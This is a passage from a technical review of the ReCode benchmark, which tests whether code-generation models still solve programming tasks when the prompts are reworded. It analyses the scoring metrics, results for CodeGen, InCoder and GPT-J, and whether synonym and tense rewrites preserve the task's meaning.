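- **G** (gained) is the number of tasks that the model fails from the original prompt but solves on at least one version.

The scores are then

Robust Pass = R / N

Robust Drop = (pass@1 − Robust Pass) / pass@1

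Robust Relative = (L + G) / N

Here pass@1 is the share of tasks the model solves from the original prompts. A robust model has a high Robust Pass and low values for the other two metrics.

A gain, where the model succeeds only after rewording, requires success on just one of the s versions, whereas Robust Pass requires success on all of them. Wang and colleagues include gains because such a model is also sensitive to wording, though they concede that calling this non-robust is arguable.

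Robust Pass does not depend on the result on the original prompt, so it can include tasks that the model failed on that prompt. If it includes enough of them, Robust Drop is negative.

### Ten tasks, five versions each

In this invented example, a model solves six of ten tasks from the original prompts, so pass@1 is 0.6.

| Task | Original prompt | Versions solved (of 5) | Counts towards Robust Pass | Change |
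|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | solved | 5 each | yes | none |
| 4 | solved | 4 | no | lost |
| 5 | solved | 1 | no | lost |
| 6 | solved | 0 | no | lost |
| 7 | failed | 5 | yes | gained |
| 8 | failed | 1 | no | gained |
| 9 and 10 | failed | 0 each | no | none |

Four of the ten tasks count towards Robust Pass, so it is 0.4. The pass rate on the original prompts is 0.6, so Robust Drop is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 33%. Three tasks are lost and two are gained, so Robust Relative is 5/10, or 50%.

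Tasks 4 and 6 count the same in the scores, although the model handles four of the five wordings of task 4 and none of task 6. Task 8 counts as a gain even though the model still fails four of its five wordings. The model succeeds on 26 of the 50 reworded prompts, or 52%, a relative drop of only 13% from the original 60%.

### What the scores miss for one model

CodeGen-16B-mono is an openly available 16-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, specialised in Python. It solved about 50 of HumanEval's 164 tasks from the original prompts. The table gives its published scores for the four rewrites, with task counts calculated from the rates.

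| Rewrite | Versions per task | Tasks in Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative | Results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 1 | 50 | 0.00% | 7.32% | 12 |
| Future tense | 1 | 51 | −2.00% | 6.71% | 11 |
| Synonym insertion | 5 | 37 | 26.00% | 15.85% | 26 |
| Synonym substitution | 5 | 33 | 34.00% | 15.24% | 25 |

The past tense changed about 12 results, as measured by Robust Relative. Because the total stayed at 50, the model must have lost about six tasks and gained about six others. Robust Drop is therefore zero, even though the gains don't help a programmer whose task is among the losses. With the future tense, the model gained about six tasks and lost about five, so Robust Drop is slightly below zero and the change appears to help slightly.

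Robust Relative has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't separate gains from losses. Insertion changed one more result than substitution, yet its Robust Drop is much smaller. Robust Relative also divides by all 164 tasks, including the many that the model fails whatever the wording. The six tasks lost to the past tense are under 4% of the benchmark but 12% of the tasks that the model solved with the original wording. A very weak model can therefore get a low Robust Relative by failing almost everything.

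Robust Pass mixes ability with stability. CodeGen-16B-mono solves 50 tasks before rewording and scores 0.201 under substitution, but a model that solves only 33 tasks and loses none to rewording would get the same score.

Even together, the scores don't always give the number of losses. For substitution, the net fall is 17 tasks, but the model may have originally failed some of the 33 tasks in Robust Pass, and each of those implies one more loss beyond the 17. The published figures fit anything from 17 losses and eight gains to 21 losses and four gains.

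### Five chances to fail, or one

ReCode's synonym test is stricter than its tense test. The model has to write a correct program for each of five random synonym rewrites of a docstring, but for only one tense rewrite. Wang and colleagues nevertheless give both kinds of score the same label, with a subscript 5.

Testing more versions of each docstring could make the measured drop larger. As a rough calculation, suppose each synonym version made the model fail 8% of the tasks it had solved, and failures on different versions were independent. The model would then pass all five versions on 0.92⁵, or about 66%, of those tasks. That is a 34% drop, the same as the published figure for substitution, even though 8% per version is less than the 12% of solved tasks that the model lost to a single past-tense version.

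This is only an illustration, because nobody has established that the failures are independent. They probably aren't, since a task the model barely solves is likely to fail on several versions. Leaving gains aside, the average loss per version would be 34% if the same 17 tasks failed on every version, but 6.8% (17 out of 250) if each of the 17 failed on just one. The published scores fit both cases, so the gap between 34% and 0% is a poor measure of how much more harm a synonym does than a change of tense.

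A task that the model originally failed also has five chances to succeed after synonym rewrites, but only one after a tense rewrite. The extra losses and extra gains both raise Robust Relative for synonyms. Averaging the results of the five synonym versions, or using only the first, would give a fairer comparison with tense.

### Several programs per prompt

When the model picks tokens partly at random, the scores need more than one program per prompt. For a task x with versions x₁ to xₛ, Wang and colleagues generate n programs from each version and write fᵢ(xⱼ) for program number i from version j. They then group the programs by number, so that group i contains one program from every version. A group counts as correct only if all s programs in it pass, and rcₛ(x) is the number of correct groups among the n. The general formula is

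Robust Passₛ@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − rcₛ(x), k) / C(n, k)]

This is the pass@k formula with correct groups in place of correct programs. In their lecture slides, Wang and colleagues describe it as the chance of finding at least one "robustly correct" generation among k randomly chosen ones. Each group contains s separately written programs, although the phrase suggests a single program that stays correct across several rewordings.

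Robust Drop keeps its form:

Robust Dropₛ@k = (pass@k − Robust Passₛ@k) / pass@k

Robust Relative needs two more counts, which also use the n programs from the original prompt. The first, rcₛ⁻(x), is the number of groups in which the original program passes and at least one reworded program fails. The second, rcₛ⁺(x), is the number in which the original fails and at least one reworded program passes. Then

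Robust Relativeₛ@k = average over tasks of [2 − C(n − rcₛ⁻(x), k) / C(n, k) − C(n − rcₛ⁺(x), k) / C(n, k)]

The formula includes a 2 because it adds two chances, one for a loss and one for a gain. When n and k are both 1, all three formulas reduce to the greedy ones. With more than one program per task, the same task can have both losses and gains, so Robust Relative can in principle exceed 100%.

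The grouping makes the score depend on the order of the programs, even though nothing connects program 1 from one version with program 1 from another. Suppose there are two versions with four programs each. The first version's programs pass, pass, fail and fail, and the second's pass, fail, pass and fail. Only the first group is correct, so Robust Pass at k = 1 is 0.25. If the second version's programs had come out in the same order as the first's, two groups would be correct and the score would be 0.5, although half of each version's programs pass in both cases.

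With more versions, ordinary randomness can look like sensitivity to wording. If a model has a 50% chance of passing every version of every prompt, it will pass all five versions of a given prompt only about 3% of the time. Robust Drop at k = 1 would then be about 94%, even though rewording has no effect on the model.

Wang and colleagues use only one version of each change in their sampling experiments. This removes this problem from Robust Drop for any single rewrite, but not from Robust Relative, because some results would change even if the reworded prompt were identical to the original.

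### Why five versions

Wang and colleagues chose the number of versions, s, by testing CodeGen-16B-mono under greedy decoding with s from 1 to 10. Robust Drop and Robust Relative both rose as s increased, then began to level off. The rise was larger for categories with more randomness, such as docstring changes. Because the computation required grows in proportion to s, they recommend five versions as a balance between computation and the strength of the test.

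ReCode also uses several versions to reduce variance, but with worst-case scoring, extra versions make the test harder too. Suppose the software in the ten-task example had made only the first version of each task, and the model solved that version for task 4 but not for tasks 5 and 8. Robust Pass would be 0.5 and Robust Drop would be 17%, half the drop with five versions, even though the model and the kind of rewrite are the same. An average over versions would become steadier as s grew, without drifting in one direction.

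Scores are comparable only if they use the same number of versions, s. *CodeFort* (2024), a study of training methods for robustness, uses ten versions to widen the gaps between models, so its Robust Drop figures can't be compared with ReCode's.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of programs per prompt, using one version of each change and a low sampling temperature of 0.2. The table gives the results for docstring changes on HumanEval, with k = 1.

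| Score | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.287 | 0.308 | 0.306 |
| Robust Pass | 0.128 | 0.140 | 0.143 |
| Robust Drop | 55.32% | 54.46% | 53.34% |
| Robust Relative | 15.85% | 16.77% | 16.55% |

These drops are so large because the figures combine all ten docstring changes, and a task counts as solved only if the model solves it under every one. Generating more programs per prompt made little difference. *CodeFort* cites this result to justify using only five, but the evidence comes from tests with one version of each change. With ten versions, random sampling has many more chances to produce a failure, and a single failure makes the whole group count as failed.

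The Robust Relative row looks wrong. With one program per prompt, the model solved about 47 tasks from the original prompts and 21 after rewording, a net loss of 26. A Robust Relative of 15.85% is also 26 tasks, which would mean that none of the ten docstring changes turned a failure into a success. Under greedy decoding, changing the docstring to the past tense alone did so about six times. The table probably leaves out tasks that went from failure to success, and its figures for the other three categories of change are consistent with this.

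Wang and colleagues generated 100 programs per prompt and varied k. Robust Drop stayed roughly constant because pass@k and Robust Pass rose together as the model got more attempts. Robust Relative increased with k, since every additional program is another chance for a result to change, so a Robust Relative figure is hard to interpret without knowing k.

### Worst case or average

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a simpler score based on averages, called Relative Degradation. It has the same formula as Robust Drop but uses the ordinary pass@k on reworded prompts in place of Robust Pass. The two scores are the same when each task has only one reworded version, as in ReCode's tense tests. In the ten-task example, averaging over all five versions gives the 13% drop, while using the worst case gives 33%.

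Another option is to average changes in both directions. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) calculates how often an output measure changes per altered input. This method gives 32% for the pass-or-fail results in the ten-task example, compared with a Robust Relative of 50%. The study also excludes alterations that left the input unchanged, and the same exclusion would help with tense rewrites that change nothing.

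A programmer who wants to know whether one docstring will produce working code needs the average score, because the model will receive only that wording. Worst-case scoring suits a company that wants a tool to produce working code for a task however each developer phrases it. Even then, passing on five random versions doesn't guarantee this, because a sixth might fail.

Worst-case scoring also depends much more on the quality of the rewrites than averaging does. If one in ten synonym versions were misleading, spread at random, about 41% of tasks would have at least one among their five. A single misleading version can make a task count as a failure, but it affects only a fifth of that task's result in an average. Adversarial attacks favour misleading words in a similar way, but worst-case scoring does so when the results are scored. The average is the safer score for synonyms that nobody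 has checked. Publishing the result for every version would let readers calculate both scores.

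## What ReCode found for synonyms and tense

Wang and colleagues ran the docstring tests on nine openly available models. Six are CodeGen models in three sizes (2, 6 and 16 billion parameters), each with a "multi" version for six programming languages and a "mono" version for Python. The others are two sizes of Meta's InCoder (1 and 6 billion parameters) and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. Every model wrote one program per prompt using greedy decoding.

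These models date from 2021 and 2022, so the results are not a guide to current ones. With the original prompts, they solved 17 to 50 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and 125 to 396 of MBPP's 974. (Task counts in this section are calculated from the published rates.) For the weakest model, a single HumanEval task changes Robust Drop by almost six percentage points, so the MBPP figures deserve more weight.

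### Drops by type of rewrite

The table gives Robust Drop for CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest of the nine models, under all ten docstring changes. Because of the worst-case scoring, only rows with the same number of versions are strictly comparable.

| Docstring change | Versions | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 5 | 34.00% | 42.68% |
| Synonym insertion | 5 | 26.00% | 28.79% |
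| Past tense | 1 | 0.00% | 1.01% |
| Future tense | 1 | −2.00% | 1.52% |
| Back-translation through German | 1 | 20.00% | 4.80% |
| Random inflection (word endings) | 5 | 12.00% | 1.77% |
| Stray or missing spaces | 5 | 42.00% | 29.29% |
| Random capitals | 5 | 42.00% | 34.60% |
| Mistyped letters | 5 | 38.00% | 31.06% |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 5 | 32.00% | 25.25% |

On MBPP, synonym substitution lowered performance more than any other docstring change for seven of the nine models, including this one. Tense changes had almost no effect. This contrast held for all nine models, although the size of the drops varied a lot.

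| Rewrite | HumanEval, range over nine models | MBPP, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 28.12% to 50.00% | 39.16% to 79.20% |
| Synonym insertion | 21.05% to 39.53% | 24.92% to 59.20% |
| Past tense | −7.89% to 12.50% | −5.38% to 6.40% |
| Future tense | −2.63% to 17.65% | −3.23% to 7.22% |

The largest drop was 79.20%, for InCoder-1B on MBPP, which solved 125 tasks from the original prompts and only 26 under all five substitutions. The same model's 17.65% drop for the future tense on HumanEval represents only three tasks out of 17.

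Insertion is in some ways better evidence than substitution because it keeps the original word in the prompt, so the extra word can mislead the model without removing information it needs. Even so, CodeGen-16B-mono lost a net 114 of the 396 MBPP tasks it had solved. Substitution did more damage than insertion for every model on MBPP, by 6 to 20 points. Part of that gap is presumably due to losing the original word, and part may be because substitution also changes stop words.

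The effect of a synonym also depends on where it appears. In a separate test, ReCode replaces words in function names with synonyms, again in five versions. On this test, CodeGen-16B-mono had a Robust Drop of 0.00% on HumanEval and 5.56% on MBPP. A name has only a few words to change, but the result suggests that the model depended much more on the docstring than on the name.

Wang and colleagues attribute the models' lower robustness on MBPP than on HumanEval to MBPP's more varied code style, such as indenting by a single space. That doesn't explain the docstring results very well. Synonym substitution did more damage on MBPP for all nine models, but back-translation did less damage there for eight of the nine. If unfamiliar code style made the models generally fragile, both changes should have done more damage on MBPP. A more likely reason is that MBPP's descriptions are usually one sentence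 long. A bad synonym can therefore obscure most of the information the model is given, while a competent translation of one short sentence has few opportunities to introduce errors.

### Why stray spaces did more damage than synonyms

Adding and deleting spaces made CodeGen-16B-mono fail more HumanEval tasks than replacing words did. In ReCode's example, "which are" becomes "whichare", which a human reader corrects without noticing. Random capitals, as in "WriTe a fUnctiOn", leave every word in place but caused as many failures as the space changes.

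These edits probably cause trouble because a model reads text as tokens. A misplaced space or capital can break a common word into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. Mistyped letters have a similar effect, and Wang and colleagues give an example. The HumanEval task `truncate_number` asks for the decimal part of a number, so 3.5 should give 0.5. With typos such as "Retuxn the decimal pert", CodeGen-16B-mono wrote a program that adds the integer part to the decimal part, which returns the original number, even though the worked example in the prompt still showed the right answer.

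The HumanEval result therefore weakens the case that synonyms themselves cause the failures, rather than unusual text in general. Equal drops could still have different causes if the spaces and the synonyms caused failures on different tasks.

The published scores show that more than half of the HumanEval tasks CodeGen-16B-mono lost to synonym substitution were also lost to spacing changes. The model solved 29 tasks under all five spacing versions and 21 under every version of all ten docstring changes, so at most eight of the tasks it solved under every spacing version can have failed under substitution. The model lost at least 17 tasks to substitution, so at least nine of those also failed under a spacing change.

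On MBPP, however, the model solved 280 tasks under the spacing versions but only 227 under substitution, so substitution caused failures on at least 53 tasks that the model had solved despite the spacing errors. Substitution also hurt all nine models more than spacing errors did on MBPP, by 4 to 24 points. On HumanEval, spacing errors were worse for five models and substitution for two, with two ties.

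Synonyms evidently have an extra effect on MBPP, but the cause is unclear from the scores. The models may have depended on particular words in a way a programmer would not. Or the software may have changed the meaning of the request, for example by replacing "string" with "chain", in which case a competent programmer could have failed too. Under either explanation, scores should drop more on short descriptions.

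The spacing test is also an imperfect baseline, because its edits can change a docstring's meaning. A space inside "10", for example, would turn one number into two. Doubling an existing space between words would be a better control, since it would leave every word and number intact.

### What the tense results measure

Robust Drop for tense is close to zero partly because gains cancel losses. The tense change has only one version per task, so the published scores are enough to separate gains from losses. The next table does this for CodeGen-16B-mono. It also includes back-translation and renaming functions from a style like `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`, which have one version per task too.

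| Change | HumanEval: lost / gained | MBPP: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 6 / 6 | 18 / 14 |
| Future tense | 5 / 6 | 25 / 19 |
| Function name style | 4 / 2 | 34 / 35 |
| Back-translation | 14 / 4 | 40 / 21 |

The naming change, a cosmetic change to the function's name, is a useful baseline because it neither adds nor removes information. On MBPP, it altered 69 results, while changing the docstring to the past tense altered 32 and changing it to the future tense altered 44. On HumanEval, the tense changes altered more results than the naming change, but only by about five or six.

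The tense edits were tiny, and docstrings made up of imperatives and infinitives may not have changed at all. This is a simpler explanation for the result than that the model understood the docstring's grammar and saw that tense was irrelevant. It also fits Wang and colleagues' automatic similarity score for past-tense MBPP docstrings, which averages 1.00, the maximum. The naming change, by contrast, affects every function whose name has more than one word.

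Unchanged docstrings could greatly lower the measured loss rate. After the change to past tense, the model failed 18 of the 396 MBPP tasks it had solved before, or 4.5%. If the software could change a verb in only 100 of those 396 docstrings, all 18 losses would come from those 100 tasks, and the loss rate for changed docstrings would be 18%.

Random inflection is a tougher test than the tense changes because it changes verb tenses and also switches nouns between singular and plural. Its printed version of the regular-expression docstring alters seven words, including "find", which becomes "found", and "characters", which becomes "character". This is worse English than either tense version, and the model had to succeed on five random versions. But Robust Drop on MBPP was only 1.77%, compared with 42.68% for synonym substitution, which changes three words in its printed example.

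Both tests use five versions, so the scoring rule can't explain that gap. Gains hidden inside Robust Drop can't explain it either, because the published scores imply at most 55 losses from random inflection on MBPP and at least 169 from substitution. This model was far more sensitive to which words were used than to their inflection.

That is good news for programmers who write careless English, but it isn't evidence that the models understand grammar. A model that ignored verb endings and plurals would also score well, since "find", "word", "4 character", "string" and "regex" are enough to identify the task. A test of grammatical understanding would need some docstrings in which grammar changes the required program. For example, "Return the events that have started" and "return the events that will start" differ only in tense but require different code. ReCode has no such pairs because its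 rewrites are supposed to preserve the task.

Changing a docstring's tense seemed to lower performance slightly on average. ReCode tested nine models on two benchmarks with two tenses, giving 36 scores. Robust Drop was positive in 24 of them, negative in 11 and zero in one. The scores share the same tasks and rewrites, so they aren't 36 independent results.

### Model size

Wang and colleagues found that the larger models in a family generally had a higher Robust Pass, but they suspected that these models might also be overfitting, or fitting the details of the training data too closely to cope with variations. The table gives the synonym substitution results on MBPP for the Python versions of CodeGen, which show why they suspected this.

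| Model | Solved from original prompts | Solved under all five versions | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Results changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 309 | 188 | 0.193 | 39.16% | 222 |
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 352 | 207 | 0.213 | 41.19% | 266 |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 396 | 227 | 0.233 | 42.68% | 294 |

Robust Pass rises with model size, so a programmer would still prefer the largest model. But Robust Drop rises too, meaning the 16-billion-parameter model lost a larger share of its original performance than smaller models did.

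Chance alone could easily produce the 3.5-point rise in Robust Drop. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points if the tasks solved by the smallest and largest models were independent samples, though this is a rough check because both models attempted the same tasks. The multi versions show a larger increase on MBPP, from 48.39% at 2 billion parameters to 61.70% at 16 billion, which is harder to attribute to chance. On HumanEval, substitution's Robust Drop is lower for the largest model than for the smallest in both versions. InCoder shows the opposite pattern, with a lower drop for its larger model on MBPP and a higher one on HumanEval.

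Other docstring changes don't follow a consistent pattern either. From CodeGen-2B-mono to CodeGen-16B-mono, the drops for spacing errors, random capitals and both kinds of letter error all got smaller on MBPP and larger on HumanEval. If larger models generally relied too heavily on the exact text of their training data, one would expect these drops to get larger on both benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues base their suspicion mainly on Robust Relative, which rose on average from 27.90% to 35.91% between the 2-billion and 16-billion mono models. But Robust Relative divides the number of changed results by the total number of tasks, so a model that solves more tasks has more correct results that can become wrong. In the substitution table, the number of changed results grew by 32% and the number of tasks originally solved grew by 28%, so almost all of the increase could come from greater ability.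 Robust Drop adjusts for ability, and its average over ReCode's four categories of change and both benchmarks rose only from 50.0% to 51.1%.

Even a real increase in Robust Drop wouldn't establish overfitting. The 16-billion model solved a net 87 more MBPP tasks than the 2-billion model from the original prompts, but only a net 39 more under all five substitutions. The newly solved tasks are probably hard ones that the larger model only just manages, so a small change to the prompt is enough to make it fail. Comparing the models only on tasks that both originally solved would remove this effect. If the larger model were still more fragile on those tasks, overfitting would be a more plausible explanation.

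### Spurious features and training data

To explain differences between model families, Wang and colleagues suggest that CodeGen may rely on spurious features, patterns that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data but aren't part of the task. For instance, a model might link the word "string" to a familiar piece of code without using the rest of the sentence. Replacing "string" with a synonym would break that link.

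Wang and colleagues compare models with 6 billion parameters. CodeGen solved more tasks than InCoder and GPT-J before and after the changes, but they report that it did worse on Robust Drop and Robust Relative, which measure how much results change. They conclude that CodeGen's ability doesn't generalise robustly. The abstract of their conference paper nevertheless lists "better robustness for CodeGen over InCoder and GPT-J" among the findings. Robust Pass supports that claim, while the conclusion about generalisation depends on the other two scores.

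For synonym substitution, the claim about Robust Drop is wrong. Both 6-billion CodeGen models had smaller drops than InCoder-6B and GPT-J on both benchmarks. On MBPP, the mono version dropped 41.19% and the multi version 64.19%, compared with 68.04% for InCoder and 76.92% for GPT-J. With all ten docstring changes combined, CodeGen did worse than InCoder on HumanEval but better than both InCoder and GPT-J on MBPP. CodeGen's Robust Relative for substitution was higher, as expected, because the CodeGen models had solved more tasks and so had more to lose.

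Wang and colleagues also suggest that CodeGen's higher scores before and after the changes may come from more diverse training data. Within the CodeGen family, though, the version specialised in Python had a smaller substitution drop on MBPP than the multilingual version at every size, by 9 points at 2 billion parameters, 23 at 6 billion and 19 at 16 billion. Extra training on Python seems to have helped more than training on other languages, at least on this test. The comparison between families is harder to interpret because they differ in design as well as data, and Wang and colleagues left the experiments that would separate these causes to later work.

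ReCode words both explanations cautiously, saying that models "may" use spurious features and that size "may risk" overfitting. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of ReCode's researchers, reprints the study and repeats the suggestion that models may learn to generalise in a non-robust way. This hypothesis is still reasonable, but a drop in performance after rewording can't confirm it, because a misleading synonym or a general sensitivity to unusual text could cause the same drop.

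Results for individual words would be more informative. If replacing "write" in "write a function" broke programs as often as replacing a word that defines the task, the models would be reacting to something other than the request. If failures were more common when words such as "string" were replaced, researchers could check whether the synonyms had the right sense.

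## Whether the rewrites keep the task's meaning, 2022 to 2024

ReCode's software sometimes makes a docstring a worse instruction by choosing a bad synonym, such as "chain" for "string" or "equal" for "are". If a code model then writes a faulty program, the substitution may be at fault rather than the model. This objection is especially important for the synonym results, because synonym substitution caused the largest drop in performance of any docstring change for most of the models ReCode tested on MBPP. Wang and colleagues responded to it with human ratings and similarity scores. Two other research groups had people write, check or correct the rewrites before giving them to any model.

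### Four kinds of damage

A rewrite can damage a docstring in at least four ways.

| Error | Example | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word sense | "odd" becomes "queer" in a task about odd numbers | The sentence no longer identifies the right numbers |
| Changed technical term | "string" becomes "chain" | A word with a fixed meaning in programming is gone |
| Broken grammar | "words which are" becomes "words which was" | The sentence is clumsy but clear |
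| Changed requirement | "the last number" becomes "the lowest number" | The sentence is clear but describes a different program |

The "odd" example comes from *NLPerturbator*, and the "string" and "which was" examples come from ReCode. The change from "last" to "lowest" is invented, but WordNet lists the two words as synonyms in the sense of last place.

One swap, such as "chain", can cause more than one kind of damage. Technical terms should still have a separate row because a synonym can match the right sense of a term and still change the task. "Sequence" is a fair synonym for "list" in ordinary English, but Python has several kinds of sequence, and a function that returns the wrong kind can fail its tests.

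The worst error in a rewording test is to change the requirement. A model that follows the new wording exactly will then fail, and nobody who reads only the new wording will notice the error.

Software that takes synonyms from WordNet without checking the context probably often picks the wrong sense. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 word swaps by PWWS, a WordNet-based attack on text classifiers. Only 20.2% of the new words matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% had a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. These figures may not hold for ReCode, because an attack favours swaps that mislead a classifier and because Chiang and Lee used software to identify the original senses. But ReCode's software also seems to lack an effective way to choose the sense, so its error rate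 could well be high.

Automatic filters miss many bad rewrites. Chiang and Lee found that similarity checks let many invalid swaps through and that a grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms, the kind of error in "which was".

A badly worded rewrite doesn't always explain a model's wrong answer, though. *CodeFort* includes a ReCode rewrite of the task `find_tuples` that replaces "have" with "induce" and "given" with "yield", both of which have the wrong sense. The new docstring asks for "tuples which induce all element divisible by k from the yield list of tuples". A 6-billion-parameter model responded with a program that checks only the first number in each tuple, even though the docstring still says "all element".

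But that sentence still contains the word "all", and the prompt's first worked example also contradicts the model's program. With k = 6, the example leaves out the tuple (12, 18, 21) because 21 isn't divisible by 6, but the program would include it. A second model, trained for robustness in the CodeFort paper, wrote code that checks every number in each tuple. The prompt evidently still contained enough information, so the first model's failure was at least partly due to the model itself.

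The most direct way to settle such cases would be to give programmers the reworded prompts and test the code they write. Wang and colleagues instead used ratings, which take much less work to collect.

### ReCode's human ratings

Wang and colleagues recruited software engineers online, chose people who had done well in a strict coding interview, and ran practice rounds before the real ratings. Five annotators saw each item.

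Five annotators compared 150 original prompts, 100 from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval, with altered versions. They scored each pair 1 if the meaning was exactly the same, 0.5 if it changed slightly and 0 if it changed completely. The mean score was 0.92 on both benchmarks. For 90% of the pairs, at least three annotators chose 1.

A shuffled set of 300 prompts, half of them altered, was rated for naturalness, with 1 meaning natural, 0.5 possible but rare, and 0 not natural. The original prompts averaged 0.92 on both HumanEval and MBPP, while the altered ones averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to typing errors and random capitals.

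The annotators agreed more about meaning than about naturalness. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for naturalness. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement over naturalness to people's different preferences for code.

The annotators' ratings are reasonable evidence that most of ReCode's altered prompts keep their meaning. The annotators were qualified, and they seem to have compared whole prompts rather than isolated words, which suits the test because the model also receives the whole prompt. But the ratings don't show whether synonym substitution in particular keeps the meaning, because Wang and colleagues published only pooled ratings for all kinds of change.

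ReCode's similarity tables list 28 kinds of change. If the 150 sampled pairs covered them evenly, only about five were synonym substitutions in docstrings. The annotators could have rejected all five and the pooled figure could still have been 90%, which allows for 15 rejected pairs.

Many of the other changes could hardly alter the meaning. Eighteen of the 28 kinds affect only function names or the syntax or layout of half-written code, for example by adding an empty line. If all 18 scored a perfect 1, the ten docstring changes would need to average only 0.78 for an overall mean of 0.92. If typing errors and stray capitals, which are among those ten, scored well, substitution could have scored far below 0.78.

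Rabbi and colleagues nevertheless classed all ten of ReCode's docstring changes as preserving meaning when they used them to compare robustness across programming languages in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025).

### Similarity scores

Wang and colleagues published one measure separately for each docstring change, the cosine similarity between the original docstrings and their altered versions. They calculated it with a sentence encoder (a model that turns sentences into numbers), and the maximum score is 1. The table gives the average scores for six of the ten changes.

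| Docstring change | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past tense | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Future tense | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Back-translation through German | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Synonym insertion | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Synonym substitution | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The average score over all ten changes was 0.93 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the quality of the rewrites, although they consider the human ratings more reliable. The scores give less support for synonym substitution, which scored lowest of all ten changes on MBPP, while on HumanEval only mistyped letters scored lower.

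A high similarity score wouldn't prove that the task is the same. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tested 60 encoders on small changes to 1,000 Reddit comments. They replaced a word with a synonym of the right sense in one version of each comment and negated the sentence in others, for instance by putting "not" before "illegal". They thought no automatic process could choose synonyms and antonyms well enough, so they spent 72 hours choosing them by hand.

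Most of the encoders trained on a broad collection of 1.17 billion sentence pairs gave the negated sentence a higher similarity score than the sentence with the synonym. This group includes ReCode's encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. The training data helps explain the result, because it includes many question-and-answer pairs, and a negated answer can still match its question. Only 0.24% of the data consisted of pairs that teach an encoder to separate contradictory statements.

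*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes training the same encoder further on examples of negation so that its scores reflect the difference negation makes. Without such training, "return the prime numbers" and "return the numbers that are not prime" could get a high similarity score even though no program can satisfy both.

Low similarity scores can mislead too. Random capitals turned one function name, `intersperse`, into `intErspErse`, and the score fell to 0.21, even though a programmer would read both names the same way.

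The perfect docstring score for random capitals is easier to accept, since any reader would agree that the meaning hadn't changed. On HumanEval, those capitals hurt CodeGen-16B-mono more than synonym substitution did, so changed meaning can't explain ReCode's docstring failures in general, though it could still explain many of the failures after substitution.

### Equivalent descriptions for GitHub Copilot

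*On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* dealt with the objection by using paraphrases of whole sentences and putting more work into checking them. The study covered 892 Java methods (functions) from 33 open-source projects. Each method came with tests that ran at least 75% of its statements. The researchers took the first sentence of the existing documentation as the original description and obtained up to three paraphrases of it:

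- One of four researchers read the method's code and its description, then wrote a new description by hand.
- PEGASUS, a neural network trained to paraphrase, produced another.
- Translation software turned the description into French and back into English.

Two researchers independently judged whether each automatic paraphrase was equivalent to the original, and a third settled their disagreements. They rejected 225 of the 891 paraphrases from PEGASUS (25%) and 104 of the 792 from translation (13%). The translation software returned the other 100 descriptions unchanged.

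Unlike a WordNet lookup, these tools use the whole sentence, but they still changed the meaning fairly often. Wang and colleagues describe back-translation as a reliable source of high-quality docstrings. The Copilot study used French where ReCode used German, and its descriptions came from real Java projects, so the 13% may not carry over to ReCode. Still, the figure is a good reason to check every paraphrase rather than a sample.

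The researchers then removed the body of each method and had Copilot rewrite it from each description, leaving the rest of the file in place. The test results for the handwritten paraphrases follow.

| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Passed with both descriptions | 98 |
| Passed only with the original | 14 |
| Passed only with the paraphrase | 24 |
| Passed with neither | 756 |

With the paraphrased descriptions, Copilot failed on 14 of the 112 methods it had got right with the originals, or 12.5%. It also got 24 right that it had failed with the originals, so it did slightly better overall. By ReCode's formulas, with one version per task, Robust Drop would be about −9% and Robust Relative about 4%. The study emphasises that 28% of the methods that passed at all did so with only one of the two descriptions.

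Its other main finding is that Copilot wrote different code for 408 of the 892 methods (46%) when given a handwritten paraphrase of the description. Most of the methods failed their tests whichever description Copilot received, so the 46% is not the share of programs that the rewording broke.

Experienced Java programmers wrote the handwritten paraphrases with the code in front of them, so the loss of 14 working methods is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than a similar loss in ReCode would be. Nobody else checked these paraphrases for equivalence, but two people did check the automatic ones, which gave very similar results.

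A researcher who can see the code may write a clearer description than the original, which could be why gains outnumbered losses. The researchers made only one request per description, so if Copilot's answers vary between identical requests, some of the changes in the results are noise. The tests also missed some differences in behavior. In one case, the original method moved only two-dimensional points, while Copilot's version also moved three-dimensional ones and still passed.

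The study can't isolate the effect of synonyms. Half of the handwritten paraphrases differed from their originals in more than 70% of the words, so vocabulary, grammar and word order changed together.

### Synonyms corrected by hand

*NLPerturbator* tested synonym substitution separately and had people inspect every rewritten prompt. Its researchers were dissatisfied with random changes that programmers might never make, so they first looked for realistic ones. They drew on 43 papers about the robustness of language models, and on their own experience, to list 25 kinds of change to a prompt's English. They then surveyed people in industry, research and open-source development, and kept only the replies from the 52 of 57 respondents who had used a language model to write code.

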